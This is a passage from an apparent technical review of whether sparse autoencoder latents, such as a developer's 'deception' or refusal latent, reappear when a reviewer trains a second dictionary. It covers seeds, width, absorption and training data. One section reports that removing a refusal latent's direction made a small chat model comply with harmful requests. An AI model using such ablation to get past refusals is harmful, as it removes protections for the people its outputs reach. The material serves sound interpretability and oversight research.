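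The reviewer needs to know the probability that the developer's specific latent will reappear in a second dictionary. This could be well above or below the average across latents, because the developer's latent isn't a random draw from the dictionary. Failing to find it in a properly trained second dictionary would be very surprising if the probability were 0.99, but expected if it were 0.02, even if the developer had described the latent accurately.

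Estimating this probability directly takes many runs. One new dictionary gives an estimate of either 0 or 1. If the latent appears in all of five new dictionaries, its probability could still be as low as 0.55, because at that probability five matches in a row happen about 5% of the time. Even with the 95 comparisons on GPT-2, the estimate for a latent with a probability of 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

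It takes less compute to estimate the latent's chance of having a match from similar latents. The reviewer can use the few hundred other latents that calibrate the search, if they are chosen to fire about as often and as strongly as the one in the claim. If 95% of them have a match and the developer's latent doesn't, the failure needs an explanation, but it is unremarkable if only 10% do. The match rate among these latents is an approximation, though it should be much closer to the latent's own probability than the average over the whole dictionary.

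### Predicting stability from a single run

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* goes further and predicts whether a latent is stable from the developer's dictionary alone, without any retraining by the reviewer. It computes six statistics for each latent and combines them with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each statistic from latents already known to be stable or unstable. The table shows how well each statistic does by itself at k = 64, measured by AUROC:

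| Statistic | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding (mean cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary) | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is set to zero | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when the latent fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |

Together, the six statistics reach 0.869. Crowding and mean activation contribute the most that the other statistics can't replace.

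Latents with close neighbours were more likely to reappear. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking that every run would find an isolated direction and that crowded regions would leave more room for different solutions. One possible explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes many latents. Another is that crowded regions offer more chances of a lucky match, but two checks count against this. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, especially in crowded regions. And when the researchers rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted which latents had the best matches.

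For a single latent, an AUROC of 0.869 is helpful but not decisive. Among the latents with a clear label in the study, 76% were stable. A cut-off that correctly classifies about 79% of the stable latents and 79% of the unstable ones would be roughly compatible with this AUROC. With that cut-off, 92% of the latents classified as stable would be stable, but only 54% of those classified as unstable would be unstable. So the method is better at supporting a claim than at undermining one. The method also wasn't tested on latents that matched in only one of the other runs.

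To apply it, a reviewer needs the latent's encoder vector and bias, its activations on a large sample of text, and the developer's full decoder, because crowding depends on the latent's neighbours. The reviewer also needs a set of dictionaries to learn the weights from, though these dictionaries can come from another model. Weights learned on Pythia-70M scored 0.848 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for weights learned on Pythia-160M's own latents. On Pythia-410M, the corresponding scores were 0.819 and 0.831.

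The weights transferred less well to another family of models. On GPT-2, the Pythia weights scored 0.772 after the study rescaled each statistic to its range in GPT-2, compared with 0.823 for GPT-2's own weights. Without rescaling, they scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, because the effect on reconstruction error varies 142 times as much between latents in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M and outweighed the other statistics. The amount of training also matters, since weights learned from SAEs after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs after a billion.

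The largest model in these tests has 410 million parameters, and the widest dictionary has 16,384 latents. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is 128 times as wide. The study covers only TopK SAEs, mostly with three seeds per setting and at one layer per model. A reviewer could reasonably use the predictor to decide which claims to check with a full retraining, but its accuracy on frontier models is unknown.

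### Runs that share more than the model

All three of these seed studies used the same order of training data in every run. This isolates the effect of the starting weights but probably makes latents easier to match. An outside reviewer can rarely reproduce the developer's exact data order, so the published shares of matched latents are likely to be somewhat higher than a reviewer would find in a real check.

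Sharing the starting weights is a more serious problem. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where they start apart and converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data led both runs to the same latents.

Brzozowski and Chung tested the archetypal SAE, which builds each decoder vector as a weighted average of fixed reference points in activation space. Its developers had reported unusually stable dictionaries, but all their runs started with the same decoder vectors. Brzozowski and Chung trained such SAEs on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between two runs, defined as 1 minus the average nearest-neighbour cosine. When the runs shared a start, the distance began at zero and stayed there. When they had different random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with different random starts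 converged more closely, to a distance of about 0.17.

The same problem may affect Gemma Scope, whose SAEs reportedly all started from one random seed. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that the decoder vectors began as random directions scaled to length 1, and the encoder vectors began as copies of them. With a shared seed, two SAEs of the same width, trained on activation vectors of the same length, would presumably begin as the same dictionary.

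Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 SAEs, including several with different sparsity levels for each layer and width. If a reviewer skips the retraining and finds a close match for a latent in another Gemma Scope SAE of the same layer and width, part of the agreement could come from the two SAEs' common starting point. The reviewer could mistake the match for a replication because the SAEs differ in sparsity and may have seen the data in a different order, so they look like separate runs. This is a particular concern because Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design, whose decoder vectors were slow to leave their starting directions in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

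In two independent dictionaries of 16,384 latents, a latent and its match should have the same number only by coincidence, about once in 16,384 cases. If many latents match the latent with the same number in the other dictionary (latent 5,021 with latent 5,021, for example), the two runs almost certainly shared their starting weights.

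## What changes with the width of the dictionary

A reviewer can always choose a new seed but may not be able to match the developer's width. OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million latents may be too large for an outsider to train, and Anthropic didn't give a dictionary width for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wider dictionaries overlap less from seed to seed. Dictionaries of different widths can also divide the same concepts differently, so the developer's latent may correspond to several latents in the reviewer's dictionary, or to part of one.

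### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several more specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary gets wider. Leask and colleagues recount an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a narrow dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. A wider dictionary had three, one that fired on the letters, one on the digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found splitting in a much larger model too, where a "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

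In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* illustrates this with a latent for tokens that start with L. If the dictionary also has a latent for "lion", that latent's decoder vector can include the "starts with L" direction, and the general latent then does not fire on "lion".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found cases of absorption in Gemma Scope. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", which has its own latent. When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" latent harmed the answer far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, ablating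 that latent no longer had a significant effect, so the harm had come from that component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Composition merges independent concepts. Leask and colleagues describe an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wider dictionary might have nine, one for each combination. A blue square then activates only the "blue square" latent, and the dictionary has no latent for "blue".

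### Why the sparsity penalty rewards them

All three effects let the SAE reconstruct a token with fewer active latents. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a token contains both at strength 1. With separate latents, both activations are 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, using one latent in place of two frees one of the k places for another latent.

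Representing combinations of features takes more latents than representing each feature separately. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so a narrow dictionary has no room for most combinations. Splitting a general latent into specialised ones also takes extra latents. For example, a specialised latent can represent both the base64 part and the digit part of a digit in a base64 string. When specialised latents cover every case, the general base64 latent no longer improves the reconstruction, and it disappears.

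Absorption can happen even when an SAE has no more latents than there are features. Every "lion" token starts with L, so the lion latent can represent both features, and firing the "starts with L" latent too would only add to the sparsity penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and a single latent with an activation of 1.42 represented both features.

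When the common feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. In one case its activation was 0.20 when the feature's true strength was 1. A merged latent has a fixed direction and can't change the proportions of the two features it combines, so the common feature's latent has to supply the rest. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that such partial absorption is common in real SAEs. A reviewer who counts any activation above zero as firing would miss partial absorption.

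### Stitching latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues measured how much of a wider dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and inserted latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones. This test, which they call stitching, is the basis for their threshold of 0.7. A latent that lowers the narrower SAE's reconstruction error is novel, and one that raises it is a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted latents by each one's best decoder cosine.

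Between dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. But when Leask and colleagues compared the dictionary of 1,536 latents with the one of 768, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents, or 43%, had no close counterpart. So even a twofold difference in width can lower the match rate a lot.

The novel latents carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. One example is the "make sure" latent, which has no counterpart there. The narrower SAE's reconstruction error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive and 3.29 on inputs where it fires. The wider SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. The narrower SAE's error fell by almost 10% when all the wider SAE's latents with a best cosine of at most 0.7 were added to it. Templeton and colleagues found a similar case near the "San Francisco" latent, where the two wider dictionaries had a group of earthquake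 latents with no counterpart in the narrowest.

The reconstruction latents could replace latents in the narrower SAE. Swapping them in group by group almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some reconstruction latents had high cosine similarity with several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggests that they combine those latents.

The effect of width may also depend on the layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 latents on a small model of chemical structures. In early layers, the mean cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match at another width was above 0.92, but fewer latents had good matches in deeper layers. Safety claims usually concern middle or later layers, so a reviewer probably shouldn't rely on the early-layer figure. However, one small chemistry model is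 limited evidence.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues then asked whether latents in a wide dictionary are made of smaller parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

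The parts were generally informative. Given only the explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So a narrow dictionary may contain many of the parts of a wide dictionary's latents.

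It is less clear that GPT-2 builds Einstein from these parts. The model could have a distinct Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts, and a meta-SAE would probably break that up too. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so much of what distinguishes one latent from another was missing from the parts. Its own training favours sparse solutions, so the parts could themselves be composites. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and they don't claim that the meta-SAE's parts are the true units.

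The same doubt applies to a developer's named latent. A "toxic persona" latent from a dictionary of 2.1 million latents could be one feature of the model, or it could combine several, such as features for villains, insults and quoted speech. In either case, the latent would fire on the published passages, and steering with it would change the model's behaviour.

### What a difference in width does to a match

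Suppose the developer has a "blue square" latent, and the reviewer's dictionary has separate "blue" and "square" latents with perpendicular directions. If the developer's latent is an equal mix of the two, its cosine with each is 1/√2, or 0.71. Both latents just pass the usual threshold of 0.7, although neither means "blue square". If the developer's latent is an equal mix of three perpendicular latents, its cosine with each is 1/√3, or 0.58. All three fail, even though the reviewer's dictionary contains every part and represents the developer's direction as well as it did with two.

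Small departures from this ideal case can reverse the result. If the three parts have cosines of 0.3 with each other, the mix has a cosine of 0.73 with each of them, so all three pass. If the parts are perpendicular but one is twice as strong as the other two, the mix has a cosine of 0.82 with the strong part and 0.41 with the others. A nearest-neighbour search would return the strong part as a good match and miss the other two. For example, a "deceptive roleplay" latent could match an ordinary "roleplay" latent this way.

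Absorption has almost the opposite effect, because the directions may match very well when the firing doesn't. The general latent keeps its decoder vector when it stops firing on some cases, so its cosine with a version that still fires on them can be close to 1. The absorbing latent's direction may hardly change either. The "short" latent in Gemma Scope has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a probe found for initial S, so removing that component would give a vector with a cosine of 0.99 with the original. The latent still contributes about as much of the probe direction as the general latent would, because it fires about five times as strongly.

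Comparing encoder vectors can reveal absorption, but it can also cause a false rejection. For a general latent to stop firing on a specific concept, its encoder vector needs a negative component along that concept's direction. If one such component is as large as the main one, the vector's cosine with an encoder vector that has no negative components is 0.71. With two, it is 0.58. The strict rule used by Paulo and Belrose would therefore classify this latent as an orphan, even if its decoder vector matched perfectly.

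### Matching one latent to several

When no single latent matches well, the reviewer can look for a group of latents. Leask and colleagues build groups by linking every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose decoder cosine is above the threshold. All latents connected by a chain of links form one group. This works well in the base64 case if the general latent is close enough to all three of its replacements. But chains can also join unrelated latents, so the reviewer should compare each member directly with the developer's latent.

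The reviewer can also express the developer's direction as a combination of the reviewer's latents:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \Big\| d^A - \sum_j w_j\, d_j^B \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights } w_j .$$

This is a sparse regression. For the equal mix of "blue" and "square", it gives each latent a weight of 0.71 and reproduces the direction exactly. It also handles the mix of three, which failed the test on individual cosines.

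Firing provides a further check, but the right way to combine the latents depends on which dictionary has the narrower ones. Take an invented "deception" latent that fires on 1,000 held-out tokens. The reviewer's wider dictionary has latents for scams, false identities and broken promises:

| Reviewer's latent | Tokens on which it fires | Shared with "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 450 | 430 |
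| False identities | 300 | 280 |
| Broken promises | 200 | 170 |
| Any of the three | 950 | 880 |

The best single latent has a token overlap (IoU) of 42% with the developer's latent. The union of the three latents has an IoU of 82%, so together they cover much the same cases as the developer's latent.

For a composed latent, the reviewer needs the intersection instead. Suppose the developer's "deceptive roleplay" latent fires on 200 tokens, while the reviewer has a "deception" latent that fires on 1,000 and a "roleplay" latent that fires on 3,000. The reviewer's two latents fire together on 220 tokens, including 180 of the developer's 200. Their intersection has an IoU of 75% with the developer's latent, while their union, which covers 3,780 tokens, has an IoU of at most about 5%.

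Chanin and colleagues use k-sparse probing, a more flexible test for splitting. They train a probe on the k most useful latents and count another latent as part of the split if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, they found that two latents, one for uppercase L and one for lowercase, together identify tokens starting with L much better than one alone. A reviewer could use the same test with labelled examples of deception.

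If two latents in one dictionary overlap in direction but never fire on the same token, one may have absorbed cases from the other. *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* proposes searching for absorption by looking for this pattern. A reviewer with the developer's whole dictionary could list the latents that overlap in direction with the "deception" latent but never fire alongside it, then read the texts that activate them most strongly for cases of deception that the "deception" latent misses.

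### When a group match is too easy

The more latents the reviewer may combine, the weaker the evidence becomes. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, choosing latents one at a time to fit a random target gives roughly these cosines between the target and the best combination:

| Latents combined | Cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.70 |

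A combination of 24 latents can pass the usual threshold by chance, without containing any part of the developer's latent, and 512 latents with weights of either sign can fit any target exactly. Two latents that reach 0.95 are much stronger evidence, because chance would give them only about 0.24. As with single matches, the reviewer should compute this baseline with vectors that have the same covariance as the activations. On real data, though, combining latents doesn't always produce a match, as Li's weighted sums in image models showed.

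A wide dictionary has many latents for individual words, so a reviewer who combines enough of them can cover almost any set of tokens with the union of their firing. The reviewer should set a maximum group size beforehand, perhaps three or four, then choose the latents using half of the text and measure the overlap on the other half.

When a feature splits, a small group of latents can be good evidence for the claim if they share a common part. The latents for scams, false identities and broken promises could be three separate concepts that only a person would group as "deception". If each is an equal mix of a shared deception direction and something of its own, their decoder vectors should have cosines of about 0.5 with each other. Cosines near zero would suggest that the model has no shared deception direction, or at least that these latents don't contain it. The group would support the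 claim that the model represents deception if its latents have a substantial common part, their combined direction is close to the developer's, and together they cover most of the same tokens, even though the reviewer's dictionary has no single latent for deception.

Even a perfect fit confirms much less in the case of composition. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs, and the regression fits the sum of any pair exactly, including absurd ones such as "French text plus apostrophes". A good control is to add two random latents from the developer's dictionary and fit their sum the same way. If the sum fits as well as the developer's latent does, the fit shows that the reviewer's dictionary contains the parts, but not that the model represents the combination as a unit. A narrower dictionary can't settle this by itself, so the reviewer needs one wide enough to have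 room for the combined latent.

### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues give a rough idea of how wide that is. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. To decide whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet explained these latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept.

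Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. This gives approximately:

| Width | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
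| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

Even the widest dictionary lacked latents for some things the model could name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The reconstructions could still include information about the other boroughs through combinations of latents. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a dictionary without a New York City latent could represent the city by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. This is an example of the composed case in which the reviewer's dictionary has latents for the parts of a feature but none for the whole.

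A reviewer can use the same rule to estimate how many latents to train. Suppose the developer's concept appears once in 500,000 tokens. If the developer's dictionary has 2.1 million live latents, the concept is about four times as common as it needs to be for an even chance of having a latent, so the developer would probably find one. If the reviewer's dictionary has 65,536 latents, all live, a concept needs to appear about once in 66,000 tokens for an even chance. The developer's concept is less than a seventh as common as that, so the reviewer's search would most likely fail even if the developer's claim were correct. For an even chance, the reviewer would need about 500,000 live latents, or roughly 770,000 in total if 35% of them are dead.

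Matching the developer's width may not be enough near the even-chance frequency, where a dictionary of that width has latents for only half of the concepts. The developer's dictionary may have a latent that the reviewer's lacks simply because the two cover different halves. The rule is also an extrapolation for small dictionaries, since the narrowest in the study had a million latents.

A concept's frequency is easier to estimate for a borough than for deception, which has no fixed name. Templeton and colleagues counted exact names, and still got some errors with words like "lead", which is both a metal and a verb. For deception, a reviewer could label a sample of ordinary text. This gives a better estimate than counting the tokens on which the developer's latent fires, because the latent may also fire weakly on related text and make the concept seem more common than it is. Broad concepts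 like deception are probably common enough to have a latent in a fairly narrow dictionary, but one particular kind of deception may not be.

It therefore helps to know, before training anything, whether the developer's latent is broad or narrow. A reviewer with a much narrower dictionary can reasonably look for a broad latent but should expect to find a narrow one only as a combination of parts. With a much wider dictionary, the reviewer has to look for several narrower latents and gaps in the general one. The simplest option is to use about as many live latents as the developer did, if the developer discloses the number and the reviewer has the resources.

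### Training several widths at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations alone, and so did its first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full set. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

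$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Including the first 2,048 latents' own reconstruction error in the loss removes much of the reward for absorption. Suppose "starts with L" is among those latents and "lion" comes later. If the "starts with L" latent did not fire on "lion", the full dictionary could still reconstruct the token, but the first 2,048 latents would do it badly, and the loss would rise. The general latent therefore has to keep firing even when the dictionary also contains a more specific one.

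With 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Identifying each first letter took one latent on average in the Matryoshka SAE and three in the BatchTopK SAE. They also followed a latent for female words in a model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, it fired on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". At 1,000 latents, it no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent covering all the names.

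The drawbacks were modest. Training took about 50% longer, and the share of variance explained at that sparsity fell from 72% to 70%. Composition became less common but didn't disappear. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE still explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder vectors, compared with 55% for an ordinary SAE. On a model trained on chess games, the Matryoshka design was no better than others at recovering the state of the board, and was slightly worse when many latents were active. The person training it still has to choose the nested widths, so the design doesn't settle which width is right.

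A reviewer who doesn't know the developer's width could train one Matryoshka SAE and search each of its levels. But if the developer used an ordinary SAE, the reviewer's general latent may disagree with the developer's on exactly the cases the developer's misses. Suppose the reviewer's "deception" latent fires on nearly all the tokens where the developer's does, and on many others. The reviewer should read those other passages before treating the low overlap as a failed match. If they contain deception, the reviewer has found the developer's feature and shown that a monitor based on the developer's latent would miss those cases.

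## What changes with training data, sparsity and compute

A reviewer who trains a second dictionary needs more than a seed and a width. They also need the model's activations, text to run the model on, a token budget, an SAE design, a target L0 and training code. Each of these can change which latents the dictionary contains. How many of them the reviewer can copy depends on what the developer discloses.

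### What to copy and what to change

The activations have to come from the developer's layer, at the same point within it, and preferably from the same snapshot of the model. Otherwise the two sets of decoder vectors may not be directions in the same space. The reviewer can copy or change everything else, and each change tests something different:

| What differs | What a match then rules out |
|---|---|
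| Seed | The latent came from one random start |
| Training text | The latent reflects the developer's choice of text |
| Design or L0 | The latent is a product of one way of enforcing sparsity |
| Code | The latent comes from a bug or a preprocessing step |

Changing only the seed at first makes sense, because if the reviewer changes everything at once and finds no match, any of the changes could be responsible. If the latent reappears under the developer's own settings, the reviewer can change the text next, and then the design and L0. A reviewer who can do only one run should probably copy the developer's settings too, but any bias from the developer's text or sparsity will then affect the match.

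The need for independent code is easy to overlook. Korznikov et al. and Ghosh et al. trained their SAEs with the same open-source library, so a bug in it could affect both sets of results. Preprocessing also varies between projects. Ghosh et al. drop the marker token that begins each text and discard activation vectors more than ten times the reference length. If a developer keeps such vectors and the reviewer discards them, the developer's dictionary may contain latents that the reviewer's can't learn.

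### A low loss comes too early

Ghosh and colleagues measured how many tokens an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. To measure reconstruction they used "loss recovered", which is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activations. They counted latents as matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B were:

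| Training activations | Loss recovered, compared with 500 million | Encoder and decoder pairings agree | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.007 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | −0.002 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | −0.002 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 1% of the data, reconstruction was almost as good as with all of it, but hardly any latents matched. Between 25 and 50 million activations, reconstruction barely changed, while the share of latents that matched rose by 12 percentage points. ReLU SAEs on the same model had more matching latents, with 28% at 5 million activations and 47% at 50 million. BatchTopK SAEs on the other two models had fewer, reaching 18% on Qwen3-8B and 15% on Pythia-160M at 50 million.

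Many of the unmatched latents had moved partway toward a match. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million, lowering the cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the matched share from 18% to 49%. But a reviewer can't make up for short training by accepting lower cosines. In one Gemma 2 2B pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the short run responds to medical words, while its partner responds to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both latents respond to comparatives such as "more than".

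The compared runs probably shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention seeds when they describe the setup, but in two of their three example pairs the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries were independent. If the runs did share starting weights, a reviewer who uses a new seed should expect fewer matches than the table shows. Shared starting weights could also explain why the encoder and decoder pairings already agree for two thirds of latents at 5 million, even though so few latents are close to their matches.

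It's also unclear whether the short runs lacked data or training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed and used each activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because in batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. Either way, the reviewer can't judge from reconstruction alone whether training has run long enough.

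Liu found an even larger gap when training repeatedly on stored activations. On the small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. When the loss was already low, these dictionaries were still no more similar to each other than random ones. On Pythia-410M, Liu trained dictionaries of very different widths, and all of them eventually reached an average similarity of 4.3 to 4.7 times the null. Some of the apparent effect of width on agreement may therefore come from stopping training too early, although average similarity is weak evidence of how many latents match.

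A better test of training length is to train two dictionaries with different seeds and compare them each time the number of tokens doubles. While the share of matched latents is still rising, a failure to find the developer's latent could mean the runs are too short. The second run also gives the reviewer another chance to find it. But longer training won't make every latent match, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found on GPT-2.

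Training on an especially varied sample of activations is a risky way for a reviewer to make up for a small budget, because the resulting dictionary can look more interpretable while representing the model's ordinary activity less well. Ghosh and colleagues tested farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations on Gemma 2 2B, the chosen vectors were 29% longer than average, and the SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than one trained on a random sample. Across all settings, however, the latents from varied samples had better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons.

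### How much the text matters

A developer might not disclose the text its SAE was trained on, so the reviewer may have to use an ordinary web collection. On GPT-2 small, two TopK dictionaries of 12,288 latents matched on about 55% of latents when only the seed differed. The figure fell to 29% when one was trained on the Pile and the other on RedPajama, both broad collections of text, and to 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories. These were fairly short runs on one small model, but they suggest that changing the training text can reduce the overlap more than changing the seed does.

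Two dictionaries trained on the same text agree more for some texts than for others. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that dictionaries are less reproducible when the text is unlike the model's training data. They had models generate text from only a start marker, trained two TopK SAEs on it with different seeds, and counted the latents that had a one-to-one partner with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, the two dictionaries shared 29% of their latents. This model had not been trained to follow instructions, and pairs trained on three datasets of instructions and answers shared 22%, 22% and 13%. The effect was much weaker on Pythia 1.4B, where the pairs shared 71% for the model's own text and two of the datasets, and 61% for the third.

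On five other models, Cho and colleagues found no such advantage for the model's own text, which never gave a higher share than both the Pile and FineWeb. So a reviewer without the developer's text loses little reproducibility by using a broad web collection, at least between the reviewer's own runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share was only 9–11% with any of the three texts. That SAE was trained on just 150 million tokens, and given the results on training length, the low share may be due more to the short training than to the model.

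The clearest example for a safety claim is *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. It starts from a known "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It compares two ReLU SAEs, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, formatted as chat messages, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

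The chat-trained SAE had a latent that fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing this latent's direction from the model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction. The closest latent in the Pile-trained SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing it was less effective. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did.

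A reviewer who trained an SAE on the Pile could therefore wrongly conclude that a developer's refusal feature was missing. The reviewer would get little warning from the usual quality measures, since the Pile-trained SAE still explained 75% of the variance on chat text, compared with 81% for the chat-trained SAE.

The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. This is useful if the reviewer can get only the base model. However, the result comes from one small model, with one SAE per combination of model and text, and without more seeds it's hard to tell how much of each difference is due to chance.

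### Rare features and targeted data

Harmful requests are much rarer in the Pile than in chat logs, and some safety-relevant concepts are rare in both. A concept that appears once per million tokens will appear about 500 times in a training run of 500 million tokens, but only about five times in a run of 5 million. Judging by the concept counts for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary also needs more latents to represent rarer concepts.

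Instead of training a very wide dictionary, a developer can add text about the concept to the training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an informal experiment that did this. Even the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After Anthropic added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on passages about modifying pathogens, and another important latent fired on passages about the dispersal of viral particles.

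In a dictionary with 65,536 live latents, a concept needs to appear about once in 66,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent, so one that appears once in a million tokens would probably not get one. If the reviewer takes 1% of the training tokens from passages in which the concept appears once every 100 tokens, its overall frequency rises to about one in 10,000, well above that rate.

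But the reviewer could do the same for almost any topic, so the second run is no longer a fully untargeted check. The latent may also be narrower than the concept. If one language model wrote all the added passages as emails between colleagues, the SAE could learn a latent for deceptive office emails, or just for that model's way of writing them. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that very narrow training data would cause more feature splitting, because an SAE with few concepts to learn could use its spare latents for niche combinations. Nobody in that discussion had tested this.

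A match with the developer's vector is still informative when the reviewer has added text about deception to the SAE's training data. The added text can make the SAE devote a latent to deception, but the latent's direction also depends on how the model represents that text. To check how much the added text contributed, the reviewer can test the latent on natural examples from other sources. The reviewer can also add the same amount of text about an arbitrary topic, such as complaints about train delays, and see whether an equally clean latent appears. If it does, the existence of a clean "deception" latent is weak evidence by itself, and the reviewer has to rely on its similarity to the developer's vector.

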